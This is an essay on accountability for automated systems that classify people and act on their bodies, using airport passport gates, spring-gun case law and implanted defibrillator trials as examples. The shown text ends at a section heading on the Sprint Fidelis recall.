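# Automated Systems That Classify People and Act on Their Bodies Without Human Review

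## What these systems do and what accountability requires

Sensing and response systems measure a person, assign that person to a category and act on the person's body or movement without anyone reviewing the individual case first. Examples include an implanted defibrillator that shocks a failing heart, a shop door that stays locked when it detects an unfamiliar face, and a gun that selects its own target. Writers in surveillance studies and the philosophy of technology have argued that such action weakens accountability, because it is hard to say who must answer for the result when no person made the decision.

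### From sensor to response

The automated passport gates at Copenhagen Airport are a mild example. Møhl (2019) describes them in *Border control and blurred responsibilities at the airport*, based on five months of fieldwork with the border police. A traveller scans a biometric European passport, and a glass door opens onto a small enclosure with a second glass door. Inside, the traveller looks at a camera, and software compares the live image of the face with the passport photograph. The second door opens if the two are similar enough. Otherwise it stays shut and a border guard has to step in.

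The sensors here are the camera and the passport reader. The measurement is a score for how similar the two pictures are. There are two categories, match and no match, and the threshold is the score that divides them. The response is what the glass door does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), writing about automation in general, divided the work similarly into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate any of these steps and leave the rest to people.

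A sensor rarely measures what its owner wants to know. The police want to know whether a traveller is the person to whom a state issued the passport, but the camera only shows them what the traveller looks like. In *Unblinking Eyes*, a paper on the ethics of automated CCTV, Macnish (2012) imagines software that sounds an alarm when someone bends down beside a car for a while. Car thieves do this, but so do people tying a shoelace, patting a dog or having a coughing fit, and the software puts them in the same category as the thief unless a programmer has provided for each case.

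A category can also fit some groups worse than others. Macnish cites measurements that put the mean walking speed at 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. Crowd-monitoring software tuned on Western pedestrians might therefore flag an ordinary walker from elsewhere as odd. A bias in the code affects everyone who passes the sensor, rather than only the people a prejudiced guard sees. But one correction to the code can remove the bias everywhere at once, which no one can do with a workforce of guards.

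### Who filters and who decides

Macnish's scale of automation depends on who filters the information and who decides what to do about it. In manual surveillance, an operator does both. In partial automation, the computer filters and the operator decides. In full automation, the computer does both. Macnish favours keeping an operator, but says the operator must take part while the process is running, so auditing the logs a month later does not make a fully automated system partially automated.

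A single machine can fall at more than one point on this scale, so it is safer to classify each response than the whole device. When the Copenhagen gate finds a match, it opens without a guard's decision, so that response is fully automated. When it finds no match, the gate holds the traveller briefly on its own, but a guard decides what happens next.

The common phrase "a human in the loop" can refer to any of three roles people have in relation to these gates. At the manual passport booths, an officer does human review, examining each case before the traveller passes. At the automated gates, a guard in a glass booth has an override. The guard watches six gates, follows the checks on a screen and can overrule the machine. The police agencies, the airport company and the gates' developer, Vision-Box, set the rule by negotiating in advance how close a match the software must find, but they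 never examine the travellers' cases.

Human review holds a case until the reviewer decides, whereas an override lets the response go ahead unless someone intervenes. An override is therefore useful only if there is time to intervene before serious harm is done. A guard who notices a stuck traveller after ten seconds can still open the door with little lost, but a guard who notices a gunshot after ten seconds is too late to stop it. The people who set the rules have as much time as they want, and their choice affects more people than any guard's, but they don't know the individuals involved.

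### Errors and the threshold

A false positive is a person the system wrongly puts in the category that triggers the response. A false negative is a person who belongs in that category but whom the system misses. Which error counts as a false positive and which as a false negative depends on the response. At the passport gate, the response is keeping the door shut, so a false positive is a rightful passport holder whom the gate stops, and a false negative is an impostor who gets through.

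In an invented example, 10,000 travellers use the gates in a day and 10 of them carry someone else's passport. The software scores each comparison from 0 to 100, and the people in charge can choose the score a traveller needs to pass.

| Score needed to pass | Rightful holders stopped (false positives) | Impostors stopped | Impostors who pass (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 200 | 9 | 1 |
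| 70 | 50 | 6 | 4 |

Lowering the required score from 80 to 70 spares 150 honest travellers and lets in three more impostors. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but as long as some honest travellers score lower than some impostors, every setting will produce at least one kind. Because impostors are rare, 200 of the 209 people stopped at the stricter setting have done nothing wrong, even though the gate catches nine out of ten impostors.

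The people who choose the threshold thus decide who will bear the errors, and they have interests of their own. Møhl reports that the airport company in Copenhagen wanted passengers to cross the border faster, and lowering the threshold was one way for the parties to achieve this.

Screening programmes run by people show the same imbalance. In the SPOT programme, officers of the US Transportation Security Administration watched an estimated 2 billion air passengers for signs of fear or deception between May 2004 and August 2008. Macnish takes the results from the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress. The officers sent 151,943 passengers to a second screening and 14,104 of those to an interview. There were 1,083 arrests, none for a terrorist offence, so more than nine in ten interviews ended without an arrest. At least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots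 passed through airports where SPOT operated, and its officers caught none of them.

For Macnish, whether false positives are acceptable depends on when they occur and how much harm they do, not on their number alone. A passenger at whom an officer takes a second look loses little and may never know of it, and the next check can correct the mistake. An interview is a greater burden. Flagging more people at the start can even make sense, since it misses fewer real targets, provided that somebody clears the innocent before anything happens to them. A drastic final step makes a false positive far more harmful. Macnish compares an operator whose approval sends an officer to ask questions with one whose approval fires a remote-controlled gun.

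A fully automated system may have no later stage at which its first mistake about a person can be corrected, in which case that person bears the full consequences.

### When the response lands on a body

A speed camera that reads number plates and issues fines is also fully automated, but it sends the fine by letter, and the driver can dispute it and may never pay. An alert to a security guard is even milder, since the guard can decide to ignore it.

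When a system acts on someone's body or movement, the effect is immediate and any appeal comes afterwards. An authority can cancel a fine after a successful appeal, but a successful complaint about an electric shock cannot undo the shock. The complainant may get compensation or an apology, and the maker may have to alter the device. How much this matters varies widely. A traveller held behind a glass door for half a minute is delayed until a guard opens it. A shock is brief but may injure, and a gunshot may kill the person, who then cannot complain.

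A person stopped by an automated system also has nobody there to persuade. Macnish gives the example of ticket barriers on the London Underground. If passengers need a smartcard to get through, a bank card to get the smartcard and an address to get the bank card, a homeless person may have no way in and no chance to explain or plead. A human ticket inspector might have been unfair, but could also have made an exception.

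Speed still has merits, because waiting for a reviewer is not cautious when the delay itself injures the person. Macnish notes that a remote operator may deliberate too long over a scene where someone on the spot would have stepped in.

### What it means to answer for an act

This section uses "accountability" in the sense proposed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an ombudsman, a professional tribunal or a journalist. This definition is narrower than the word's frequent use as general praise for good government, and one can check whether a particular case meets it. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, also by Bovens, calls this accountability as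 a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue, the quality that people admire in a conscientious official.

Under Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, even if none follow. Otherwise it is only volunteering information. A manufacturer that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a particular forum can question it about them and judge the answers. Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes every means of directing conduct, including orders and rules set beforehand. A guard who overrides a gate is therefore exercising control, but this is not yet accountability because no one has explained anything to anyone.

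The actor in this definition is a person or an organisation. A gate cannot justify what it did or be meaningfully punished, so a forum has to look for the people behind it. The forum may then face what Bovens, following the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to the outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four responses. The forum can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at its head, any member for the conduct of the whole, or each individual for their own part. Bovens thinks the last is the fairest basis for punishment. Holding the organisation to account is often more practical, because a court can do so without first working out which employee made the mistake. A company may therefore be answerable for an automated system even when no single engineer can be found to blame.

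Bovens was writing about European public institutions, whereas private firms make or run many of these machines. The definition carries over without much strain, because courts and regulators can act as forums for firms as well as for officials. It yields four questions to ask of any sensing and response system, and the position of the affected person supplies one more:

1. Who is the identifiable author of the act?
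2. Who must explain it?
3. Who can question it?
4. Who bears consequences?
5. Could the affected person stop or correct it in time?

The last question, about stopping a machine in the act, concerns control and falls outside Bovens's definition of accountability, which covers past conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise places accountability basically after the event, even where a forum monitors the actor throughout. The question belongs on the list because a person whom a machine is hurting needs it to stop sooner than they need an explanation. A system can also do well on one question and poorly on another. At the Copenhagen gates, a guard is watching and can open the door, which is a good answer to the fifth question. The answer to the first is poor, because Møhl found it was never really clear which of the many public and private bodies at the airport took part in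 a given border measure, or to what extent.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The media scholar Mark Andrejevic argues in *Automated Media* (2020) that pervasive monitoring, combined with automated decisions, creates forms of power that "pose challenges to democratic forms of accountability".

The strong form of the claim is that no one is accountable for what these systems do, because the machine acted and no person decided. Some philosophers go further and describe a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one could fairly be held responsible even if a forum tried. As a statement about all such systems, the strong claim is false if even one identifiable person or company has had to explain a machine's act to a forum that could impose consequences.

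The weak form is that someone does answer, but later or from further away. For example, the manufacturer who set a threshold two years ago might answer instead of the guard at the door. This is harder to test. All accountability comes after the act, so the answer has to come later than it would have from a human decision-maker, or too late to help the person affected. A distant forum is also not always powerless. Bovens points out that actors who expect a bad verdict often change their conduct in advance, so a court that sits years after an injury may still influence where the next manufacturer sets its threshold.

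Any such comparison must also describe the human alternative fairly. Besides the gates, Møhl studied the spot checks that Copenhagen's border police make on flights from within the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. In these checks, an officer picks out passengers by personal judgement, without an algorithm. Møhl concluded that these checks blurred responsibility as well, because the officer's discretion obscured the grounds for stopping one passenger and not another.

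## Spring guns and the liability of the person who sets them

A spring gun is a firearm, often a shotgun, rigged to fire when somebody trips a wire or opens a door. English landowners used them against poachers two centuries ago, so courts have long had to decide who is liable when a machine injures someone in its owner's absence.

A spring gun is cruder than a passport gate. It detects only that its wire has moved and does not classify people, so it shoots a burglar, a lost child and a police officer alike. In effect, the owner has classified them in advance by treating anyone who trips the wire as a thief. But the gun does act on a body immediately, with no human to review or override it, so it can be used to test the claim that no one is accountable for what such machines do.

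### English law from 1820 to 1828

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), the Court of King's Bench refused damages to a trespasser wounded by a spring gun. He had known there were guns on the land and had gone in anyway, so the judges treated him as having accepted the risk. On that view, an owner could keep a loaded spring gun on his land if he gave proper warning.

Seven years later, Parliament passed the Spring-Gun Act 1827, which banned spring guns, mantraps and other "engines" calculated to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm. The Court of Appeal, in *R v Cockburn* (2008), traced the Act to the poverty and hunger that followed the Napoleonic Wars, when people often trespassed to find food and landowners set guns and mantraps for them. Parliament re-enacted the ban in 1861, with an exception for devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. The *Offences Against The Person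 Act, 1861*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, also covers anyone who knowingly allows such a device to remain, so an occupier can be liable for one that somebody else installed.

The court decided *Bird v Holbrook* on 9 May 1828, but the shooting happened before the Act, so the judges had to apply the common law. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden that he rented about a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots worth at least £20, he and another man set a spring gun there, with wires about fifteen inches above the ground across several of the paths. He posted no notice. Bird went into the garden after a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him severely above the knee. He was nineteen, according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a case brief for law students. Anyone in the garden could have seen the wires, but Holbrook admitted that Bird had not.

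Bird won. The lack of notice was enough to distinguish him from the trespasser in *Ilott v Wilkes*, but one of the judges, Burrough, gave a broader reason. If Holbrook had been in the garden, he would have had no right even to detain Bird, let alone shoot him, and Burrough said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". This reason depends on what the owner was allowed to do rather than what the victim knew, so it is hard to see how a warning sign would help the owner.

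### The shotgun in the farmhouse

The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). In 1957 Bertha Briney inherited farmland with a house, which was unoccupied from then on. Over the next ten years, intruders broke the windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house and put up "no trespass" signs. Edward testified that he had complained many times to the sheriffs of two counties.

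On 11 June 1967, three days after another break-in, the couple fixed a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed in the north bedroom and ran a wire from the doorknob to the trigger. Edward first aimed the gun to hit an intruder in the stomach, but lowered it when Bertha suggested the legs. They left no warning, and Edward admitted under cross-examination that he had wanted to surprise any intruder.

Marvin Katko, who worked at a gas station seven miles away, knew the house from hunting nearby and thought it was abandoned. He had already taken some old bottles and fruit jars from it, and on the evening of 16 July he came back for more with Marvin McDonough. They got in by pulling a board off a porch window. When Katko opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and blew away much of his right leg above the ankle, including part of the tibia. McDonough helped him out of the house, and Katko crawled some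 distance before he reached his vehicle. He spent 40 days in hospital, about a year in a cast and another year in a brace, and the leg remained shortened and deformed.

Katko pleaded guilty to stealing property worth less than $20. The court fined him $50 and paroled him from a 60-day jail sentence. In his suit against the Brineys, a local jury awarded him $20,000 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages. His medical costs and lost earnings came to just under $3,600, so most of the actual damages must have been for pain, suffering and future disability.

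The Brineys argued on appeal that the law allowed a spring gun in a dwelling or warehouse to keep out a burglar or thief. All but one of the justices disagreed and approved the trial judge's jury instructions, under which an owner may use reasonable force to protect property but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury. An owner was justified in using a spring gun only against someone who was committing a violent felony or one punishable by death, or who was endangering human life. Breaking into an empty house to steal jars did not meet any of these conditions.

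Chief Justice Moore relied on the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American common law, which says that a landowner cannot do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he could not do in person, even if he gives notice. The institute's third Restatement still has a section on mechanical devices. Moore also quoted the US Supreme Court's remark that a landowner is no more justified in causing such an injury "than if he had held the gun and fired it". The court did not decide whether punitive damages are proper in a case like this, because the Brineys had not raised the point at trial, so the $10,000 award stood.

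Justice Larson dissented. He thought the instructions should have clearly required the jury to decide whether the Brineys meant to injure anyone seriously. Both Brineys had testified that the gun was only meant to frighten intruders, and Edward had said he didn't think the shot would go through the door "quite that hard". If the jury believed them, Larson thought, they should not be liable on the claim Katko had brought, although an owner who installed such a device carelessly might still be liable for negligence. He also objected to the punitive award as a windfall for a man injured while committing a crime.

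Larson was right that the instructions could have been clearer about intent. But the facts don't help the Brineys much. Edward had first aimed the gun at stomach height, and he never explained why he had used a loaded shell if he only wanted to make a noise. Larson himself accepted that the gun's aim could support a finding of intent to injure.

### Who answers for a spring gun

Under these cases, a person may not set a device to use force that he would have no right to use if he were present. If he does, he is liable for any injury as if he had inflicted it himself.

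This answers the question of authorship by going back to the last human decision. Nobody decided on 16 July to shoot Katko, but the Brineys had decided five weeks earlier to shoot whoever opened the door. The court held them liable even though they did not know who that would be. They had to explain themselves under oath, Katko's lawyer could question them, and they ended up owing $30,000. By Bovens's definition of accountability, this was clearly a forum holding an actor to account, which refutes the strong claim that no one is ever held accountable when a machine acts alone.

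Katko v. Briney doesn't help much with cases where it is harder to identify who is responsible. Responsibility was unusually clear there because the Brineys owned the house and the gun, chose the aim and wired the trigger themselves.

The case also gives little support to the weaker claim that someone is held responsible, but later or from further away. The Supreme Court of Iowa ruled more than three and a half years after the shooting, but a lawsuit against a man who had fired the gun by hand could have taken as long. The absence of a human made a difference at the moment of the shooting. If Edward had been standing in the bedroom, he might have seen that the intruder was a man looking for fruit jars, and shouted at him. With Edward absent, Katko could not talk to him or stop the gun.

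A person who sets a spring gun can face criminal charges as well as civil damages. Moore listed American prosecutions in which courts had treated spring-gun deaths as homicide, including a manslaughter conviction for a gun set in a vacant house in South Carolina and a murder conviction for one set in a boarded-up cabin in Washington. In England, the 1861 Act makes setting the device an offence even if it injures no one.

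Nigel Cockburn, the appellant in the 2008 English case, had rigged a heavy steel object with about twenty four-inch nails so that it swung down when someone opened his shed door. It hit an army officer who was lawfully investigating the property, and a nail punctured the forearm he had put across his face. The jury acquitted Cockburn of wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm but convicted him of setting the trap, because recognising the risk of death or serious injury was enough for that offence. An argument like the Brineys', that they never wanted to hurt anyone badly, would help much less against such a charge.

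The statute has a gap. In *R v Munks* (1964), a man had run electric wires to a French window so that his wife would get a severe shock if she tried to come in. The appeal court quashed his conviction because the wires were an electrical contrivance, not a mechanical one, and so were not an "engine". The judges in *Cockburn* later thought the prosecution in *Munks* had conceded too much, but they did not overrule the decision. A ban that lists types of machine can miss a newer machine that does the same harm. Burrough's principle avoids this problem because it depends on what the owner could lawfully have done, not on how the device works.

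### A trap that fires only at armed intruders

The Next Web, a technology news site, compares spring guns with a home-made sentry gun that tracks people by their heat. It says US law generally forbids traps that can kill a human "indiscriminately", which might suggest that a trap able to tell people apart would be acceptable.

Courts have objected to these devices because they are indiscriminate. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a Californian had wired a pistol to his garage door after finding signs of an attempted break-in. According to Quimbee's *People v. Ceballos*, two unarmed teenage boys came back to the garage, and the pistol shot one of them in the face. The Supreme Court of California pointed out that such devices endanger children, firefighters and police officers, and called them "without mercy or discretion". Indiscriminateness cannot be the only objection, though, because the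 Brineys had to pay Katko even though he was exactly the sort of intruder they had in mind. They had no right to shoot even a real thief to protect some jars.

Suppose a homeowner installs a gun with a camera and software that fires only when it detects someone carrying a firearm. This trap would not have shot the boys in California or, assuming they carried no firearm, Bird and Katko. In a Virginia case that Moore cited, a spring gun killed a police officer when he opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop. The homeowner's trap might have shot him too, because police officers usually carry guns.

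In an empty farmhouse, the trap would usually be unlawful even if the software correctly identified an armed burglar, because a burglar alone in the building threatens only property. The trap is easier to defend in an occupied home at night. A resident who was awake might be entitled to shoot an armed intruder who threatened the family, and the common-law rule allows a device to use the same force its owner could have used. The legal treatise section *§ 20.04 Spring Guns* describes the argument of those who would permit this. If the resident may use deadly force, it should not matter whether they do so personally or through an "agent" such as a spring gun. The device may even be the best protection for someone who is elderly, infirm or untrained with firearms.

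That is a serious argument, and a trap that can recognise a weapon makes it stronger. However, several problems remain.

The software will sometimes mistake a torch or a phone for a pistol. Even when it correctly detects a gun, the person carrying it may not be a threat, such as a neighbour who hears a scream and comes over with a shotgun, or a son coming home late from a hunting trip. The legal test is whether the person threatens someone's life, which a camera trained to find guns does not measure.

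The intruder also has no chance to give up. The Supreme Court of California noted that a person who is present might realise that deadly force is unnecessary. An armed burglar who hears the resident shout might drop the gun and run. A recorded warning and a ten-second delay would help, but the software would then also have to recognise surrender, such as raised hands or a gun on the floor, and allow for a deaf intruder who did not hear the warning. Someone with a good reason for being in the house would still be unable to explain it to anyone.

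The common-law rule seems to leave the owner with the risk that a trap will harm the wrong person. It excuses the force only if the owner could lawfully have shot the intruder. The Supreme Court of California described this as letting people use deadly devices "at their own risk", and it declined to apply the rule in criminal cases. Under such a rule, two owners could install the same trap with the same care, and only one of them would be liable, depending on who came in.

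The remaining difficulty is deciding who is responsible for the injury. Edward Briney set up his spring gun himself, but the owner of this trap would have bought it. If the software mistakes a child's torch for a pistol, the owner can say, more plausibly than Briney could, that he never meant to injure such a person. The manufacturer never saw the house, and the programmer chose the score at which an object counts as a gun, perhaps years earlier, with no particular victim in mind.

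Legal writers have begun to connect the old cases with newer machines. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, considers what *Katko* implies for security robots. Writers on autonomous weapons start from different law. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that it would usually be unreasonable to punish a programmer or manufacturer for a crime, because they might neither intend nor foresee what the weapon did. *War Torts Autonomous Weapon Systems and Liability*, in the *Cardozo Law Review*, proposes a limited form of strict liability, under which a victim can claim compensation without proving intent or carelessness. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns criminal punishment and the second concerns compensation. Strict liability would get the injured child some money, but it would not establish that anyone had done wrong.

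The spring-gun rule fits the owner of the trap best, because he chose to install a machine in his hallway that shoots people and switched it on. The rule might also extend to the manufacturer. A company that sells thousands of these traps doesn't know whom they will shoot, but the Brineys were liable without knowing who would open their door. If the company's tests had shown that the software sometimes mistakes a torch for a pistol, the company could hardly call the child's injury unforeseeable. Responsibility is harder to assign for a mistake that no test had revealed and that neither the owner nor the company could reasonably have expected. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases.

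## Implanted defibrillators and why their automatic shocks are accepted

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a small generator that a doctor places under the skin, usually below the collarbone, with one or more wires called leads running through a vein into the heart. When it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, it paces or shocks the heart without human review. It sometimes delivers unnecessary shocks, but it is a standard treatment for patients at risk of sudden cardiac death.

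Burrough's principle from the spring-gun cases partly explains why these automatic shocks are accepted. A doctor standing beside a patient in cardiac arrest may, and should, give a shock, so a machine may give one too. The principle doesn't settle how often the machine may shock someone by mistake, or who is responsible when it does.

### How the device classifies a rhythm

The heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. In ventricular tachycardia, an electrical fault in the ventricles makes them beat too fast. In ventricular fibrillation, they quiver and pump almost no blood. A heart can also race without needing a shock from an ICD, either because the person is exercising or because of atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers, the atria, fire chaotically and make the ventricles beat fast.

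Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, explain how their employer's devices tell these rhythms apart. The device measures the intervals between successive ventricular beats and labels each one fast or slow by comparing it with a programmed rate. When eight of the ten latest intervals are fast, a timer starts, and it resets if the count falls below six. If the timer runs out and the latest interval is fast, treatment begins unless a further test blocks it.

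These further tests are called discriminators. A healthy heart speeds up gradually during exercise, whereas ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly, so a gradual start counts against treatment. Irregular intervals also count against it, because they suggest atrial fibrillation. The device can compare the electrical shape of the beats with a stored template of the patient's normal rhythm, and a close match suggests the fast rhythm does not begin in the ventricles. If the device also has a lead in the atrium and detects that the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, it goes ahead with treatment.

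When the evidence is unclear, the design favours treatment. The device treats any rhythm above the programmed rate unless a discriminator indicates that treatment should be withheld. If it has no template of the normal rhythm, it counts the current one as a mismatch. Doctors can also switch on a second timer, which starts treatment if the fast rate lasts long enough, even when a discriminator indicates otherwise. Boston Scientific's engineers evidently thought an unnecessary shock was less bad than a missed one, which could leave someone in fibrillation.

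Treatment often starts with antitachycardia pacing, a short burst of small pulses that can end a tachycardia without a shock. If pacing fails, or the rhythm is too dangerous to try pacing, the device charges a capacitor and delivers a shock. At 240 beats a minute, eight intervals take two seconds, so with a timer of two and a half seconds, charging can begin about four and a half seconds after the rhythm starts. The shock follows some seconds later.

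### Why nobody reviews the shock first

Someone in ventricular fibrillation normally loses consciousness almost at once. In *Ventricular Fibrillation Is a Sign of Life*, Dib, Martins and Flécher (2023) describe an exceptional patient who walked into their hospital in fibrillation, but they also warn that fibrillation can cause severe and usually irreversible brain damage after three minutes.

A delayed shock is less likely to work. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* covers 3,723 people who had a witnessed cardiac arrest outside hospital. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of those who received it within six minutes of the emergency call, but this fell to 75% with longer delays. *LDIAED*, a paper on software for external defibrillators, cites survival of up to 90% when the shock comes within a minute of collapse,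 about 50% at five minutes and about 10% at nine to eleven minutes.

Human review would therefore require a cardiologist to be available around the clock to read every patient's heart tracing within seconds, over a connection that never failed. A hospital can come close to this for a patient in intensive care, but nobody can do it for everyone at home with an implant.

Defibrillators in public places often rely on a person to deliver the shock. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes "automated" machines, which advise a shock that the operator must deliver, from "automatic" ones, which deliver it themselves. A bystander using an automated machine can check that nobody is touching the patient but usually can't read the heart rhythm, so having them press the button adds little review of the diagnosis.

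A slower ventricular tachycardia allows more time for review if the patient is still awake. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* points out that ICDs sometimes treat a tachycardia that would have stopped by itself, in a patient with few or no symptoms. It proposes that patients could confirm the treatment through a mobile app, which would make the person about to receive the shock the reviewer. The app would have to let treatment go ahead if nobody answered, because the patient might have passed out. This is only a proposal, but it means that lack of time is a good reason for skipping review in fibrillation and a weaker one for some other rhythms that ICDs treat.

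### Wrong shocks and a trial of later ones

The MADIT-II trial found that implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) improved survival among people who had had a heart attack and whose hearts pumped weakly. Cardiologists call a shock inappropriate if the patient had no ventricular arrhythmia. According to *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks in MADIT II* (2008), 83 of the 719 patients with ICDs (11.5%) received at least one inappropriate shock. Inappropriate shocks accounted for 184 of the 590 shock episodes, nearly a third. Atrial fibrillation set off 44% of the inappropriate episodes, other fast rhythms from above the ventricles set off 36%, and the device misread the signal in the remaining 20%.

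Patients who received inappropriate shocks were also more than twice as likely to die during follow-up. The shocks may not have caused these deaths, since a sicker heart may be more prone to both atrial fibrillation and failure.

Doctors originally programmed ICDs to treat quickly. The MADIT-RIT trial tested whether waiting was better. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients with no history of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation to one of three settings. The figures below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012). In the table, "therapy" means pacing or a shock.

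| Setting | When the device treats (beats per minute) | Any inappropriate therapy | Inappropriate shock | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 after 2.5 seconds; 200 or more after 1 second | 20% | 4% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 or more after 2.5 seconds; only monitors at 170–199 | 4% | 2% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170–199 after 60 seconds; 200–249 after 12 seconds; 250 or more after 2.5 seconds | 5% | 3% | 4.3% |

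Most of the improvement came from less inappropriate pacing, which fell from 17% of patients to 2% and 3%. The differences in inappropriate shocks were small enough to be due to chance. Deaths fell by about half in the high-rate group. They also fell in the delayed group, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. About 4.5% of patients fainted in each group, so waiting did not seem to cause more fainting.

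Appropriate therapy, meaning treatment of a real ventricular arrhythmia, also fell, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6%. Deaths did not rise, which suggests that those treatments had not been saving lives and that many of the slower tachycardias would probably have stopped without help. A device can classify a rhythm correctly and still treat it unnecessarily. A more lenient setting had a drawback at the passport gates, but the conventional ICD settings were so quick to treat that doctors could make them more cautious without visible harm.

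The finding on deaths rests on small numbers, roughly 34 in the conventional group and 16 in the high-rate group when calculated from the percentages. The American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis-generating and suggested that the pacing itself might do harm. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial. Zanker and colleagues recommend considering the high-rate or delayed settings for patients like those in the trial. They recommend individual programming for people who have already had a dangerous arrhythmia, because the trial did not study them.

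Professional societies now advise doctors on these choices. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) updates guidance that contained 32 recommendations and the corresponding settings for each manufacturer's devices. People therefore make many decisions about a shock, but they make them months or years before it happens.

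Inappropriate shocks have become less common but still occur. The American College of Cardiology's *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (2011) reported that 18% of 1,544 patients who received ICDs between 1996 and 2006 had one within five years. The newest figures, from Boersma, Amin and colleagues' *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (2026), are for a newer type of ICD from Medtronic, whose lead lies under the breastbone and outside the heart and veins. Within a year, 7.1% of patients had an inappropriate shock, down from 9.8% in an earlier trial of the device. The same paper puts the rate for conventional leads at between 2.5% and about 5% in major trials with modern programming.

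In that year, 5.9% of the patients in the Medtronic study had an appropriate shock, slightly fewer than had an inappropriate one. The device is still worthwhile because untreated fibrillation usually kills, while an inappropriate shock is painful and frightening but seldom fatal. The device correctly shocked 61 arrhythmia episodes, and all of them ended.

Young patients seem to fare worse. In *Outcomes for patients implanted with a cardioverter-defibrillator at <19 years of age*, a Swedish national study, 25 of 120 patients received inappropriate shocks, and an estimated 16% received one within five years. The proposal for a patient app cites 7% within four years for modern programming. The most common cause in the Swedish group was the device mistaking the T wave, the electrical signal of the heart resetting itself after a beat, for another beat.

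### What makes the practice acceptable

Six features help justify the automatic shocks: the patient consents, the patient is the one who benefits, researchers have tested the device in trials, the device records each event, doctors follow up with the patient, and the patient can have the shocks switched off. Imagining the practice without each feature in turn gives some idea of how much that feature matters.

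A hospital that implanted an ICD in a competent adult who had refused it would seriously wrong the patient, even if every shock were medically correct. Someone who agrees to an ICD accepts in advance a rule that will sometimes produce a wrong shock, so the doctor has to explain how often that happens. But consent can't be the whole justification. Paramedics shock unconscious strangers who haven't consented, and parents agree to ICDs on behalf of small children. People accept both because the person who receives the shock is the one who might otherwise die.

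The patient with an ICD bears both its false positives and its false negatives, so the doctor can choose the threshold by asking what is best for that patient. If the shock protected somebody else, the wearer would suffer all the false positives and another person would get the benefit. The term somatic surveillance, for technology that monitors a body and intervenes in it, covers both an ICD and a device that shocks an offender, but only the ICD is meant to help the wearer. At Copenhagen Airport, the company that wanted a more lenient threshold would not have been the one harmed by an impostor. Even with an ICD, the patient has only a chance of benefiting. Of the 706 patients whose device data Boersma and colleagues had, 55 received treatment they needed during an average of about 13 months, while the others carried the risks of the implant and had not yet needed it.

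Without trials, doctors might never have learned that the conventional settings were probably worse. A doctor whose patient's ICD had paced the heart out of a brief tachycardia would have seen the patient alive and well and naturally credited the device. People accepted the practice before MADIT-RIT too, so their acceptance is weak evidence that the settings are right.

Without the recordings that ICDs keep, doctors would struggle to tell which shocks were mistakes. A patient who blacked out can't describe the rhythm, and one who received a shock while jogging may not know whether anything was wrong. Experts produced the MADIT-II error rates by examining the stored heart signals from every episode. An independent committee did the same for the Medtronic device. However, Medtronic runs the registry and, according to the paper, its data will not be available to other researchers, so they can't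 check the committee's conclusions.

Recordings help little unless someone reads them and acts on them. In the earlier trial of the Medtronic device, 73% of the patients who had a wrong shock and kept their implant without surgery had no further wrong shocks over an average of 19 months. Doctors had reprogrammed most of their devices. Without follow-up, the same fault could keep causing shocks. *A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* describes a patient who received 22 episodes of pacing in addition to the 25 shocks.

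If the shocks could never be switched off, a terminally ill patient might spend their last hours being shocked back into a heart rhythm that could not last. In the Medtronic study, doctors turned off one patient's device as an end-of-life decision. A clinician can prevent future shocks this way, but the process is too slow for a patient to stop a shock that is seconds away. Judged only by whether the affected person can intervene in time, an ICD is hardly better than a spring gun.

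Benefit to the wearer seems the most important of the six, because the others would not make up for its absence. A device that hurt its wearer for other people's good would need a different justification, even if it were thoroughly tested and its actions were recorded. Consent is nearly as important, since an adult's refusal rules out the implant however much good it would do. Trials, recordings and follow-up give a patient reason to believe the promised benefit is real.

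### The Sprint Fidelis recall and the right to sue

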